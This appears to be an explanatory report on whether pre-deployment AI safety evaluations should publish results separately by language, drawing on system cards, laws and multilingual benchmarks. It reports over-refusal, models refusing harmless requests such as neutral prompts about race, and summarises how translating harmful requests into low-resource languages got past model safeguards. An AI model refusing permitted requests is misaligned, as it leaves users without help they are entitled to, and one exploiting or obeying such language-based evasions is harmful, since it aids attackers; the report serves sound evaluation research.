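# Should Pre-Deployment AI Safety Evaluations Be Required to Report Results by Language?

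## What reporting safety results by language means

Companies that build large language models test them for harmful behaviour before release, and the leading companies publish a summary of the results. People use these models in many languages, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in another. Some developers therefore test in several languages, then average the results into one figure. Whether they should be required to publish a separate result for each language is a fairly new question in AI policy. Medicine has faced a similar question for more than thirty years, about whether drug trials must enrol women and members of ethnic minorities and report how the drug worked in each group.

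### The tests and their terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" in roughly this sense. A legal definition has to be one that companies can check for themselves, so *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, which must exceed 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later retraining.

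In a pre-deployment safety evaluation, the developer or an outside tester checks a model for harmful behaviour or dangerous abilities before release. Some tests measure ability, such as how much a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Others measure behaviour, with testers sending requests the model should decline and counting how often it helps. The developer publishes the results in a system card, a document released with the model that can run to more than 200 pages.

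Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a typical conduct test. The harmful requests covered 16 policy areas, and Anthropic put them to the model in seven languages: English, Mandarin Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, French, Russian and Korean. It then graded whether each answer furthered the requested harm. Across all seven languages combined, 94.67% of answers from Fable 5.1 on its own did not, a figure Anthropic calls the harmless response rate. The model's unsafe response rate, the share of harmful test requests it helped with, was therefore 5.33%.

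That number reflects strict grading. Many of the answers Anthropic marked as failures discouraged drug use but still gave some procedural detail. The test requests are also far from typical. OpenAI built the main test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. An unsafe response rate of 5% means that the model helped with one in twenty of the harmful requests in the test, not that one conversation in twenty goes wrong.

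A model could reach an unsafe response rate of zero by refusing everything. Developers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, using safe prompts on sensitive subjects. Any report by language should include both rates, because a model that looks very safe in Hindi may just be refusing harmless requests from Hindi speakers.

What a safety result means also depends on which protections the tester included. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists several layers: the refusals that training instils in the model, automated classifiers that screen for misuse, and offline work to detect and disrupt abusers. OpenAI ran its main safety tests without the system-level filters, so they measured only the model's refusals. Anthropic reports results for the model alone and for the model with the standing instructions that accompany every conversation on its consumer site. Those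 instructions cut the unsafe response rate from 5.33% to 0.47% and raised over-refusal from 0% to 0.34%. Neither set of results includes the further safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. When Anthropic released the earlier Claude Fable 5, it wrote that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The distinction between a bare model and a product with filters helps in interpreting results by language. Suppose a bare model helps with 30% of harmful requests in some language. A filter that stops nine in ten of those answers lowers the product's rate to 3%, while a filter that works well only in English might stop half of them and leave the rate at 15%. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading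 developers, notes emerging evidence that safety can weaken outside English and says it is unclear whether the model, the filters or both are at fault. It recommends testing the model and the product separately because the remedy depends on where the failure lies.

### Three demands that people confuse

A call for "multilingual safety testing" can mean that developers should test in many languages, that they should publish what they find in each, or that their models should meet a standard in each. A developer can satisfy any one of these without satisfying the others.

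How many languages to test is a separate question from whether to publish results for each one. The world has more than 7,000 spoken languages, and most multilingual safety benchmarks include between 10 and 20, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Nobody proposes to test all of them in depth. The Forum suggests full testing for a set of high-priority languages, basic testing for some others, and a minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, which have little text available for training and testing models. Anthropic tested in seven languages but reported a single figure for all seven, so it addressed the demand for wider testing without publishing results by language.

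Reporting by language means publishing a separate result, with its uncertainty, for each language tested, rather than one pooled result for all languages. The Forum's brief, which deals with weapons and hacking risks, recommends separate results. It also recommends a breakdown by dialect or script where relevant, type of harm, method of testing and disagreement between graders, which is more than most advocates would ask for. The advice is not binding on companies. A requirement only to report by language would be quite easy to meet, because a company could comply fully by testing only in English and Spanish and publishing both results. Swahili speakers would learn from those results only that the company had not tested in their language, but they could not learn even that from a pooled figure with no list of languages.

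Unlike a reporting requirement, a standard regulates the product itself. If the law capped the unsafe response rate at, say, 5% in every supported language, a developer whose model exceeded the cap would have to retrain the model, strengthen the filters, drop support for that language or delay the release. A regulator could enforce the cap without making the results public.

A coverage requirement means paying for translators, native speakers and graders. Publishing the results adds little to that expense in theory, but a figure for one language is worth publishing only if it is based on enough prompts. A standard may prevent a launch. Much of the argument over a reporting requirement is about coverage or standards. The three are connected, since a company cannot publish a result it never measured, and a poor published result creates pressure to improve it.

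### Ten languages, one of them weak

Suppose a developer tests a model in ten languages, with the same number of harmful requests in each. The model responds safely 97% of the time in nine languages and 70% of the time in the tenth. The pooled figure is (9 × 97 + 70) ÷ 10, or 94.3%. A reader who sees only that number cannot tell this model from one that scores 94.3% in every language. But in the tenth language, the model responds unsafely to 30% of harmful requests, ten times the rate in the other nine.

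A pooled figure can also hide a decline between versions of a model. Suppose the developer retrains the model, and the nine strong languages rise from 97% to 98% while the weak one falls from 70% to 61%. The pooled figure is still exactly 94.3%. Testing more languages can make the problem worse, because each language then has less effect on the average. If the developer adds ten more languages at 97%, the pooled figure rises to 95.65%, although nothing has changed for speakers of the weak language.

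Equal weights could be considered arbitrary, and the average could instead weight each language by its use. If the tenth language makes up 1% of traffic, the weighted average is 0.99 × 97 + 0.01 × 70, or 96.7%, which almost completely hides that language's low score. This is arguably the better average for a developer who wants to know how the model does across its users as a whole. But 1% can be a lot of people. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, and 1% of that is seven million.

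The example is invented, but pooled safety scores have hidden large differences in real tests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside "scaffolds", software that organises a task into steps or divides it among several calls to a model. One scaffold lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points on average. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Someone who saw only the average would have wrongly expected Llama 4's score on that benchmark to fall. These differences are between models, so they are not evidence that safety differs between languages. The measurement itself may also have caused some of the change, because this scaffold often removed the answer options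 from multiple-choice questions.

### Why clinical trials are the comparison

A randomised trial assigns participants to groups by chance, typically one that receives a treatment and one that does not, so that a difference in outcome reflects the treatment rather than who took it. The main result is the average effect across all participants. A subgroup analysis estimates the effect within a set of participants who share an observable characteristic, such as being female or over 75.

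Safety evaluations, like drug trials, test a product on a sample before release and then apply the average result to people who differ from the sample and from one another. *From concepts, theory, and evidence of heterogeneity of treatment effects* notes that relying on trial data assumes the people in the trial accurately represent the individual patient, who probably differs from them in age, illness or habits. The average can mislead badly when effects vary between patients. *Understanding heterogeneity of treatment effect in critical care trials* gives the example of a beneficial result that comes from a large effect in a few patients, with no effect or even harm in the vast majority.

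Researchers distinguish two forms of such variation, which *Dealing with heterogeneity of treatment effects* calls quantitative and qualitative. In quantitative variation, the treatment helps every subgroup but helps some more than others. In qualitative variation, which may be uncommon, it helps some subgroups and harms others. The ten-language example would be qualitative variation, because the retraining helps nine languages and harms the tenth.

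The medical literature also gives reasons to look beyond an average result and to be wary of what subgroup analyses find. Kent, Rothwell and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials*, argue that the average may not describe even a typical patient, but also that conventional subgroup analyses usually fail to detect large variations in benefit and harm. An apparent difference between subgroups can affect the label of an approved drug, as *Bayesian analysis of heterogeneous treatment effects for patient-centered outcomes research* points out. As a safeguard, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to a widely used checklist for trial reports, want reports to state which subgroup analyses were pre-specified, meaning chosen before anyone saw the data, and which were post hoc, meaning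 chosen afterwards. Readers could likewise ask a developer who reports results for three languages out of twenty whether those three were chosen before or after the results were known.

Gringras, who holds a medical degree, has already applied two methods from clinical trials to AI safety evaluation. Blinding keeps the assessor from knowing which set-up produced an answer, and equivalence testing checks whether two results are close enough to treat as the same.

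The analogy with clinical trials is imperfect, mostly in ways that make safety testing easier. A subgroup analysis in a trial has to compare two differences, each between treated and untreated people, whereas a safety test yields a single rate for each language, which is simpler to compare. Testers can also give a model the same question in every language, while a trial cannot treat one patient as both a man and a woman. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes an exercise in which testers led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom gave two models translated prompts, 6,000 of them new, in ten languages and checked whether the answers changed with the language. If the translation is faithful, a difference in the answers cannot come from a difference in the questions.

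Writing more Hindi prompts for a safety evaluation is cheaper than adding older women to a clinical trial, which must find them, obtain their consent and follow them, perhaps for years, at some risk to their health. The prompts still cost money, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that tests of weapons risks require people with both native fluency and expert knowledge of chemistry, biology or nuclear science. Such people are scarce in most languages.

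The remaining difference, which makes things harder, is that some of a model's users are adversaries who can pick their language, whereas patients do not pick their subgroup to defeat the drug. For these users, the relevant figure in the ten-language example is 70%, not 94.3% or 96.7%. The Forum recommends broader language coverage for tests of deliberate attacks than for tests of ordinary use, because an attacker can exploit any language, however little normal traffic it carries. A weakness in a language with 1% of users can therefore harm people who don't speak it.

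## What developers publish now and what the rules ask for

Anthropic reports unsafe response rates for Claude Fable 5.1 of 5.33% (margin of error 0.73 percentage points) for the model on its own and 0.47% (margin of error 0.08 points) with the consumer site's standing instructions. Both rates pool all seven test languages, although Anthropic warns in the card that "output quality varies by language".

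### What a pooled figure can rule out

A pooled figure does limit how badly a model can have done in any one language. It is a weighted average:

*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₇*r*₇

Here *r* is the pooled unsafe response rate, *r*₁ to *r*₇ are the rates in the seven languages, and each *w* is the corresponding language's share of the test prompts. No term in the sum is negative, so no term can be larger than *r*. The rate in any language is therefore at most *r* divided by that language's share of the prompts.

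If the prompts are split equally, each language has a seventh of them, and the ceiling for any one language is seven times the pooled rate. That is about 37% (7 × 5.33%) for Fable 5.1 on its own and 3.3% (7 × 0.47%) with the consumer site's instructions. Using the top of each margin of error raises the ceilings to about 42% and 3.9%.

The model could have helped with 37% of harmful requests in one language only if it had helped with none in the other six, which is very unlikely. But the published number also fits less extreme cases, such as 3% in six languages and 19% in the seventh.

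Anthropic does not say in this card how it divided the prompts among languages. An equal split is a reasonable guess, because Anthropic wrote in its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it translated the same test prompts into each language. The results in the later cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview also fit an equal split, since in both cards the simple average of the results by language equals the pooled figure to two decimal places. If the split were unequal, the ceiling would be higher for any language with fewer prompts. For example, a language with 5% of the prompts could have an unsafe response rate of 100% without pushing the pooled rate above 5.33%.

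So how useful a pooled figure is depends heavily on how low it is. Someone who uses Fable 5.1 on the consumer site can be fairly confident that the model didn't do very badly on this test in any of the seven languages. A company building a Korean service on the model without those instructions learns much less, although Anthropic's production safeguards would catch some of what the model lets through.

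The same calculation gives different ceilings for different harms. On child safety requests, Fable 5.1 on its own had a pooled unsafe response rate of 0.10%. If the requests were split equally among languages, the rate in any one language could not have exceeded about 0.7%, so a table by language would add little. On requests related to disordered eating, the pooled rate was 4.31%, and the same assumption gives a ceiling of about 30%.

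### Anthropic's tables by language

Anthropic has published results by language before. According to its *Claude 4 1 System Card*, Anthropic ran the single-turn tests for Claude Opus 4.1, in which the model answers one isolated request, only in English. Three months later, for Opus 4.5, it added Arabic, French, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, chosen to balance the number of speakers against variety in script, text direction and grammar. It printed a table of results for each language below the pooled figure. Anthropic added Hindi for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and kept the table. The April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners, has the same kind of table in an appendix.

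Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in the same seven languages but reported only the pooled rate in the model's May 2026 card, as it did for Fable 5.1 in September. The table below shows the change. The fourth column assumes an equal split of prompts, and the last two rows are for the model without the consumer site's instructions.

| Claude model and date of card | Languages tested | Pooled unsafe response rate | Highest rate in one language that the pooled figure allows | Highest rate published for one language |
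|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 6 | 0.22% (± 0.03) | 1.3% | 0.41% (English) |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 7 | 0.36% (± 0.05) | 2.5% | 0.89% (English) |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 7 | 2.16% (± 0.12) | 15.1% | 2.47% (Mandarin Chinese) |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 7 | 2.02% (± 0.11) | 14.1% | None |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 7 | 5.33% (± 0.73) | 37.3% | None |

Anthropic kept changing the test, so the pooled rates do not show that the models became less safe over the year. The company reported an unsafe response rate of 0.36% for Opus 4.6 in that model's card and 0.73% two months later, after changes to the test that included adding prompts about illegal drugs.

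The Mythos Preview results show what a table by language can add. A reader with only the pooled figure could not have ruled out a rate of 15% in one language, but the table put all seven languages between 1.94% and 2.47%. Anthropic also disclosed that the model responded inappropriately to more than 25% of the test requests about illegal drugs, and that these failures explained almost all of its decline from Opus 4.6. The table shows that most of these failures did not come from a single language, because no language's rate stood out.

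English is not consistently the safest language in the tables. When Anthropic retested the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026, the unsafe response rate was 1.40% in English and 2.91% in Korean. For Opus 4.6, English had the highest rate of the seven languages at 0.89%, compared with 0.13% in Arabic and 0.22% in Hindi.

Opus 4.6 also refused more harmless requests in some of the languages where it was safer. Its over-refusal rate was 1.09% in Arabic, 1.06% in Hindi and 0.82% in Korean, but 0.37% in English. Anthropic suggested that the model balances caution slightly differently across languages. Arabic speakers got a slightly safer and slightly less helpful model than English speakers did, a difference that the pooled rates of 0.36% and 0.68% don't show. The differences are small, at most about one request in a hundred.

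Anthropic left error bars out of all these tables, so readers have to estimate which differences are noise. If the answers are independent, a language with a seventh of the prompts has a margin of error about 2.6 times (the square root of seven) as wide as the pooled one. For Opus 4.6, that turns ± 0.05 into roughly ± 0.13, and the gap of 0.76 points between English and Arabic is far too large to be noise. For Mythos Preview, the margin for one language is about ± 0.32, and the gap of 0.53 points between its best and worst languages could easily be chance, since the highest and lowest of seven noisy numbers will differ even if the languages don't.

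Anthropic may have dropped the table because it showed little. The company described the differences between languages as minimal for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and a system card is already very long. But the card that omits the table also introduced a new grader, the model that marks the answers. The old grader tended to give extreme scores, while the new one flags moderate violations that previously passed as harmless. Mythos Preview's unsafe response rate rose from 2.16% in its own card to 2.77% in the new one, although routine updates to the test may account for part of that. Outsiders cannot tell whether the newly flagged violations are spread evenly over the seven languages.

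The older tables are decent evidence that Anthropic's safety training carries over between these seven languages, so a large unreported gap between them in Fable 5.1 would be surprising. Anthropic could easily rule one out, because it has already run the test in all seven languages and would only have to publish the separate averages.

Anthropic still breaks its results down by topic. The Fable 5.1 card has separate figures for child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and election integrity. The Claude Opus 5 card uses the same layout for mental health, as do the company's online summaries of its system cards. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) lists a harmless response rate of 95.64% on disordered eating without the consumer site's instructions, slightly below the 96.89% for Opus 5. It does not split the Opus 5.5 figure by language.

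### The hardest tests are in English

Even a full table for the standard test would cover only the easiest part of Anthropic's safety testing. By early 2026, recent Claude models were scoring close to 100% on that test, so it could no longer distinguish well between them. Anthropic therefore built a harder version for Opus 4.6 and ran it only in English. In this version, harmful requests hide their purpose better and harmless ones come with elaborate justifications. Anthropic generated 5,000 prompts of each kind in each of 14 policy areas, or 140,000 in all, compared with about 6,000 handwritten prompts in the standard set.

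That version exposed a problem that the multilingual test had almost entirely missed. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of the harmless requests in the harder set, compared with 0.09% in the standard one, because it treated detailed explanations as a sign of bad faith. The standard test in Hindi could not show whether Hindi speakers who explained their requests were refused for this reason as often as English speakers, more often, or not at all. Anthropic reran the harder version for Mythos Preview with 1,000 prompts per category, again only in English.

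Anthropic also reports less about language for its tests of longer conversations, in which it simulates a user who pushes the model towards a harmful result over many messages. Models do much worse on these tests than on single requests. On its own, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of the conversations on child safety and 60% of those on suicide and self-harm, where the margin of error is 14 points. Anthropic labels its single-request results on these subjects as covering all tested languages, but it does not label the conversation results this way. When it introduced multilingual testing in November 2025, it described this as a change to its single-turn tests.

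Tests of ability cover many more languages than safety tests do. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic used a translated general-knowledge test in 42 languages, including low-resource ones such as Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and a second test in English and ten Indian languages. Its standard safety test, which checks whether the model refuses harmful requests, covered seven languages. None was low-resource, and Hindi was the only Indian one.

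Anthropic also pooled the ability results, reporting averages of 94.0% over the 42 languages and 93.0% over the 11. An average over so many languages can hide poor results in a few of them. If each of the 42 counts equally, the model could score zero in two and still average 94.0%. That is unlikely, but scores of 60% in three or four of the low-resource languages would be much less surprising and would lower the average only slightly.

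OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists accuracy on a translated knowledge test separately for each language, but it breaks down refusal results by type of harmful content rather than by language. OpenAI has a commercial reason to report ability by language, because customers in Brazil or Japan want to know how well a model works in their language before they pay for it, while fewer will ask how often it helps with harmful requests in that language.

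### How common multilingual safety reporting is

Anthropic has probably published more on this subject than most developers. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 leading models that had a system report. Of these, 20 supported many languages, but only five had reports of multilingual safety training and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The survey also covered nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and found that safety research concentrates heavily on English, with little attention even to other languages with plenty of text.

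Five out of 24 is low, especially since the survey's criterion is easier to meet than reporting results by language. A model could be among the five if its developer described red-teaming in several languages but published no rates. But the survey counted only what developers disclosed, so some of the other 19 models may have gone through multilingual tests that their developers never described. The count also dates from 2025, before several of the system cards discussed above.

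### What the rules require

None of the main rules for frontier models in the United States and the European Union requires developers to publish separate safety results for each language. California's rule comes closest because it mentions languages.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. The report must list the languages the model supports, along with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

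The law requires companies to list the languages they support and to summarise results, but the summaries do not have to say which languages were tested. A company could name 40 supported languages, assess the risks entirely in English, and still comply. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. That definition covers tests of weapons and hacking risks, but not most of the requests in Anthropic's seven-language test, such as those about drugs or disordered eating, so Anthropic publishes those results by choice. An amendment requiring the summaries to be broken down by language would still not cover those results.

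New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These duties, too, concern severe risks and incidents, and they do not require developers to break down test results by language.

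The European rules are stricter about how developers test. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also bind companies that do not sign. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

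The Code organises evaluation by type of risk and does not require results to be separated by language. But evaluations under the Code should have external validity, meaning that the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A regulator could reasonably argue that an English-only evaluation fails this condition for a model sold across the EU, which has 24 official languages. Anthropic's seven test languages include only two of the 24, English and French. But the regulator would be interpreting a general clause, and a company could answer that a model is most capable, and therefore most dangerous, in English.

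Even if the regulator won that argument, the public might not see the results. A signatory sends its full safety report to the European Commission's AI Office but has to publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. European law could therefore produce results by language that only officials read. This would help with enforcement but wouldn't help a Polish hospital choose between two models.

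US federal policy relies on voluntary testing. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and the order says it does not require licensing. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose how the framework works, so the public cannot check whether the government's testers use any language other than English.

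Only one of these instruments directly addresses multilingual testing. At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, a group of leading AI companies adopted the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One commitment is to strengthen multilingual and contextual evaluations so that AI systems work well across languages and cultures, particularly in the developing world. It is voluntary, much like the Frontier Model Forum's advice to report results separately, and there is no penalty for breaking it. The commitment is mainly about coverage, so a company could keep it while still publishing one average for all languages. It also concerns whether models work well, which is broader than whether they refuse harmful requests.

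## Tests that compare a model's safety across languages

Few developers publish safety results by language, so most of the public evidence comes from academic researchers. They give a model the same harmful requests in several languages and count how often it complies in each.

### How a translated-prompt test works

Researchers usually start from an English benchmark that sorts harmful requests by type. Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Lost in Translation*, used one with 32 categories, from theft to self-harm, and built 15,000 prompts each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

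Translating the prompts is difficult. Friedrich and colleagues first tried general language models, which often replied in the wrong language or answered the request instead of translating it. They then switched to three systems with a strong record in translation. For each prompt, they kept the version that scored best on an automatic quality measure, and they dropped the prompt if all three versions scored badly. Many researchers use machine translation with no such checks. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* and warned that automatic translation often introduces grammatical errors and shifts in meaning. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) had two translators per language correct machine translations into seven African languages.

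The model then answers every prompt in every language, and a grader marks each answer as safe or unsafe. There are usually too many answers for people to read, so the grader is often another language model, called a model judge. In the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues, 26 studies used only automated grading and four used only human graders.

The last step is to calculate each language's unsafe response rate. If a model helps with 60 of 1,000 harmful requests in English and 150 of the same 1,000 in Hindi, its rates are 6% and 15%, a gap of nine percentage points.

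A grader with only two labels will count an answer as safe if the model misunderstood the request. Akinode and colleagues therefore added a third label, "deflected", for answers that neither help nor refuse. GPT-3.5's unsafe response rate was similar in English (39.9%) and the African languages (38.1%), but it refused 56.3% of the requests in English and only 17.8% in the African languages, where it deflected 44.1%. A later model that understood Hausa better but refused no more often would be much more dangerous in Hausa.

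### The 2023 findings

Three papers from 2023 drew attention to the problem. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages raised the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The 79% figure counts a request as successful if it worked in any of several such languages, so it measures what a persistent attacker could achieve and overstates the rate in any single language.

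Deng and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 with a benchmark they built, MultiJail. Prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to draw out harmful content, even when the user was not trying to trick the model. *All Languages Matter* (2023) describes another benchmark, XSafety, for which professional translators put 2,800 prompts on 14 safety issues into nine languages besides English. *PowerBench* (2026) recounts that all four models in that study, including ChatGPT, gave unsafe answers more often in each of the nine languages than in English.

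Those models are now long out of date. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a much smaller gap for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. The model gave unsafe answers to none of 75 prompts in English and to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages. The paper explains the drop from 79% by two more years of multilingual safety training. This inference is weak because Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, less than a year after the GPT-4 test, and the 79% is not a rate for a single language.

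### Gaps between models and gaps between languages

A safety score pooled across languages would be a decent guide for most users if safety varied much less between languages than between models. More recent tests can be used to compare these two differences.

Friedrich and colleagues tested only well-resourced European languages and found that safety varied far more by model than by language. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers between 97.2% and 99.4% of the time, depending on the language, while Aya 23 8B, a model built for multilingual use, did so between 63.4% and 68.8% of the time. The gaps between languages were larger within single categories. On requests about tax crime, Llama 3 8B gave safe answers 68% of the time in Italian and at least 93% of the time in German, French and Spanish.

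*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, with 670 prompts in each language. It scored a refusal as 1, a partial answer as 0.5 and full compliance as 0. Two models scored 1.00 overall, and the rest ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap between languages was modest. On average, a model's score across all four languages was 0.03 lower than its English score.

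That comparison understates the gap, because the four-language score includes English. If *E* is the English score and *A* the average over all four languages, the average over the other three is (4*A* − *E*) ÷ 3. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so it averaged 0.49 in Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. The gap between English and those three languages is therefore 0.16, compared with the published 0.12. Naphade and colleagues do not give separate scores for the three languages, so the model could have scored much lower than 0.49 in one of them.

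The two perfect scores belong to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the test. The companies' filters blocked every prompt before it reached either model. This is good evidence that filters can work in all four languages, but the scores do not show how the models themselves would have answered. The researchers also did not measure how many harmless requests the same filters block.

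The results for African languages are less reassuring. Akinode and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5's unsafe response rate rose from 13.9% in English to an average of 32.6% in the seven African languages. The rate also rose for GPT-5.2, from 5.8% to 9.3%, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2.1% to 2.4%, but fell for Grok 4.3, from 17.9% to 11.6%.

So the language changes which model looks safer. A company choosing between Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 on the English figures would pick Haiku, which would probably be the wrong choice on this measure for a service in Yoruba or Hausa. Grok refused almost exactly as often in the African languages as in English and deflected more, so its lower rate is not a sign of better judgement.

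*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences between languages for some older models. It gave nine models a vulnerability score in each of 12 languages, where lower is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian. The amount of text available in a language doesn't explain this, because the same model scored 23.5 in Chinese. But some prompts came from native sources in each language, so the models did not receive identical requests in different languages. GPT-4o did worst in Hungarian, Korean and Chinese, where Claude was also weak, which suggests that the prompts in those languages may have been harder.

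The widest gaps come from a test of models that can use tools. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten models on 296 harmful requests, each involving a web page with relevant material that the model could open. A model could stop the harm by declining to open the page, or by opening it and then refusing to help. The researchers translated only the requests and left the pages in English.

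On average, the models opened the page for 46.9% of the harmful requests in English and 67.4% in six other languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened it for 21.3% in English and gave a harmful answer in 44.4% of those cases. In Igbo, it opened the page for 77.4% and gave a harmful answer in 79.9% of those cases. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 9% of harmful requests in English and 62% in Igbo led to a harmful answer through the page.

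Nawal and colleagues also made harmless requests, and the four commercial models opened the page for about 95% of these in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The models were therefore worse at telling the two kinds of request apart in Igbo, not just more willing to open pages in general. The small open models also opened more pages in other languages, but they then gave harmful answers less often, largely because they did not understand the request or could not write a usable reply.

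Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) covered the most languages in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They tested eight open models on 200 harmful English requests and on translations into about 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B helped with none of the English requests but with 13.7% of the translated ones. Qwen 3.5 27B helped with less than 1% of either, and Llama 3.3 70B helped with 13.0% of the English requests and 5.3% of the translated ones.

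The table below compares the two gaps in these five tests, in points on a scale of 0 to 100. The *AIR-BENCH Live* row leaves out the two models whose filters blocked everything, and the *TukaBench* row covers eight commercial models.

| Test | Languages compared with English | Gap between the best and worst models in English | Largest gap between English and other languages in one model |
|---|---|---|---|
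| Naphade and colleagues | 3, averaged | 71 | 16 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Akinode and colleagues | 7, averaged | 38 | 19 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Ning and colleagues | 11, separately | 21 | 15 (GPT-4o) |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | About 60, averaged | 13 | 14 (Olmo 3.1 32B) |
| Nawal and colleagues | 6, separately | 46 | 52 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |

The choice of model usually matters more than the language, and by a wide margin when the languages are well resourced. The last two rows of the table are exceptions, and both tests include low-resource languages. Some of the table's figures are averages, which understate the gap for the worst single language.

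For a reporting rule, the direction of the gap may matter more than its size. Some models get much worse outside English, others hardly change, and a few are least safe in English. If every model were, say, five points worse outside English, readers could correct an English figure themselves. Because the gap varies, nobody can work out a model's rate in Igbo from its rate in English without running the test in Igbo.

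### Over-refusal varies too

There is less evidence on refusals of harmless requests, and it is mixed. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 refused slightly more of these requests in Arabic, Hindi and Korean than in English.

In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English, many of them about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili. Gemini refused none in either language. The paper suggests that GPT-5.2 was reacting to particular English words rather than meaning, although the researchers could not inspect the mechanism. That would explain how a model could be too cautious in English and not cautious enough in other languages. *PowerBench* notes that Akinode and colleagues found no clear difference in over-refusal between English and African languages.

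Over-refusal also differs greatly between models. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, was among the safest models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested, giving unsafe responses to 0.4% of translated harmful requests. But it also refused 31.8% of closely matched harmless requests, compared with 3.5% for Qwen 3.5 27B, which was just as safe. The 31.8% figure may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with the "harmless" label on only 65% of the prompts that had it.

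### How well models recognise harmful text

Some multilingual benchmarks measure how well a model identifies harmful text written by someone else. Filters and model judges do this task, but a model that does it well may still give harmful answers.

In a January safety report, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and five other systems. The multilingual part covers five models and 18 languages. It uses an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts a model flags with the share of flagged texts that are actually harmful. A perfect score is 1. On a standard set of prompts in 17 languages, the models' average scores ranged only from 0.81 to 0.85, and GPT-5.2's scores ranged only from 0.84 to 0.88 across languages.

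The gaps were much wider on a second set of prompts in 13 languages, which the researchers based on each region's AI rules. GPT-5.2 had an average F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.33 for Doubao 1.8. GPT-5.2's scores ranged from 0.74 in Japanese to 0.91 in Arabic and Portuguese. Scores again differed more between models than between languages, and the differences between languages may partly come from the regional rules rather than the languages themselves. F1 also combines missed harms and false alarms, so a low score in Japanese could mean that a filter exposes users to harm or that it blocks harmless requests.

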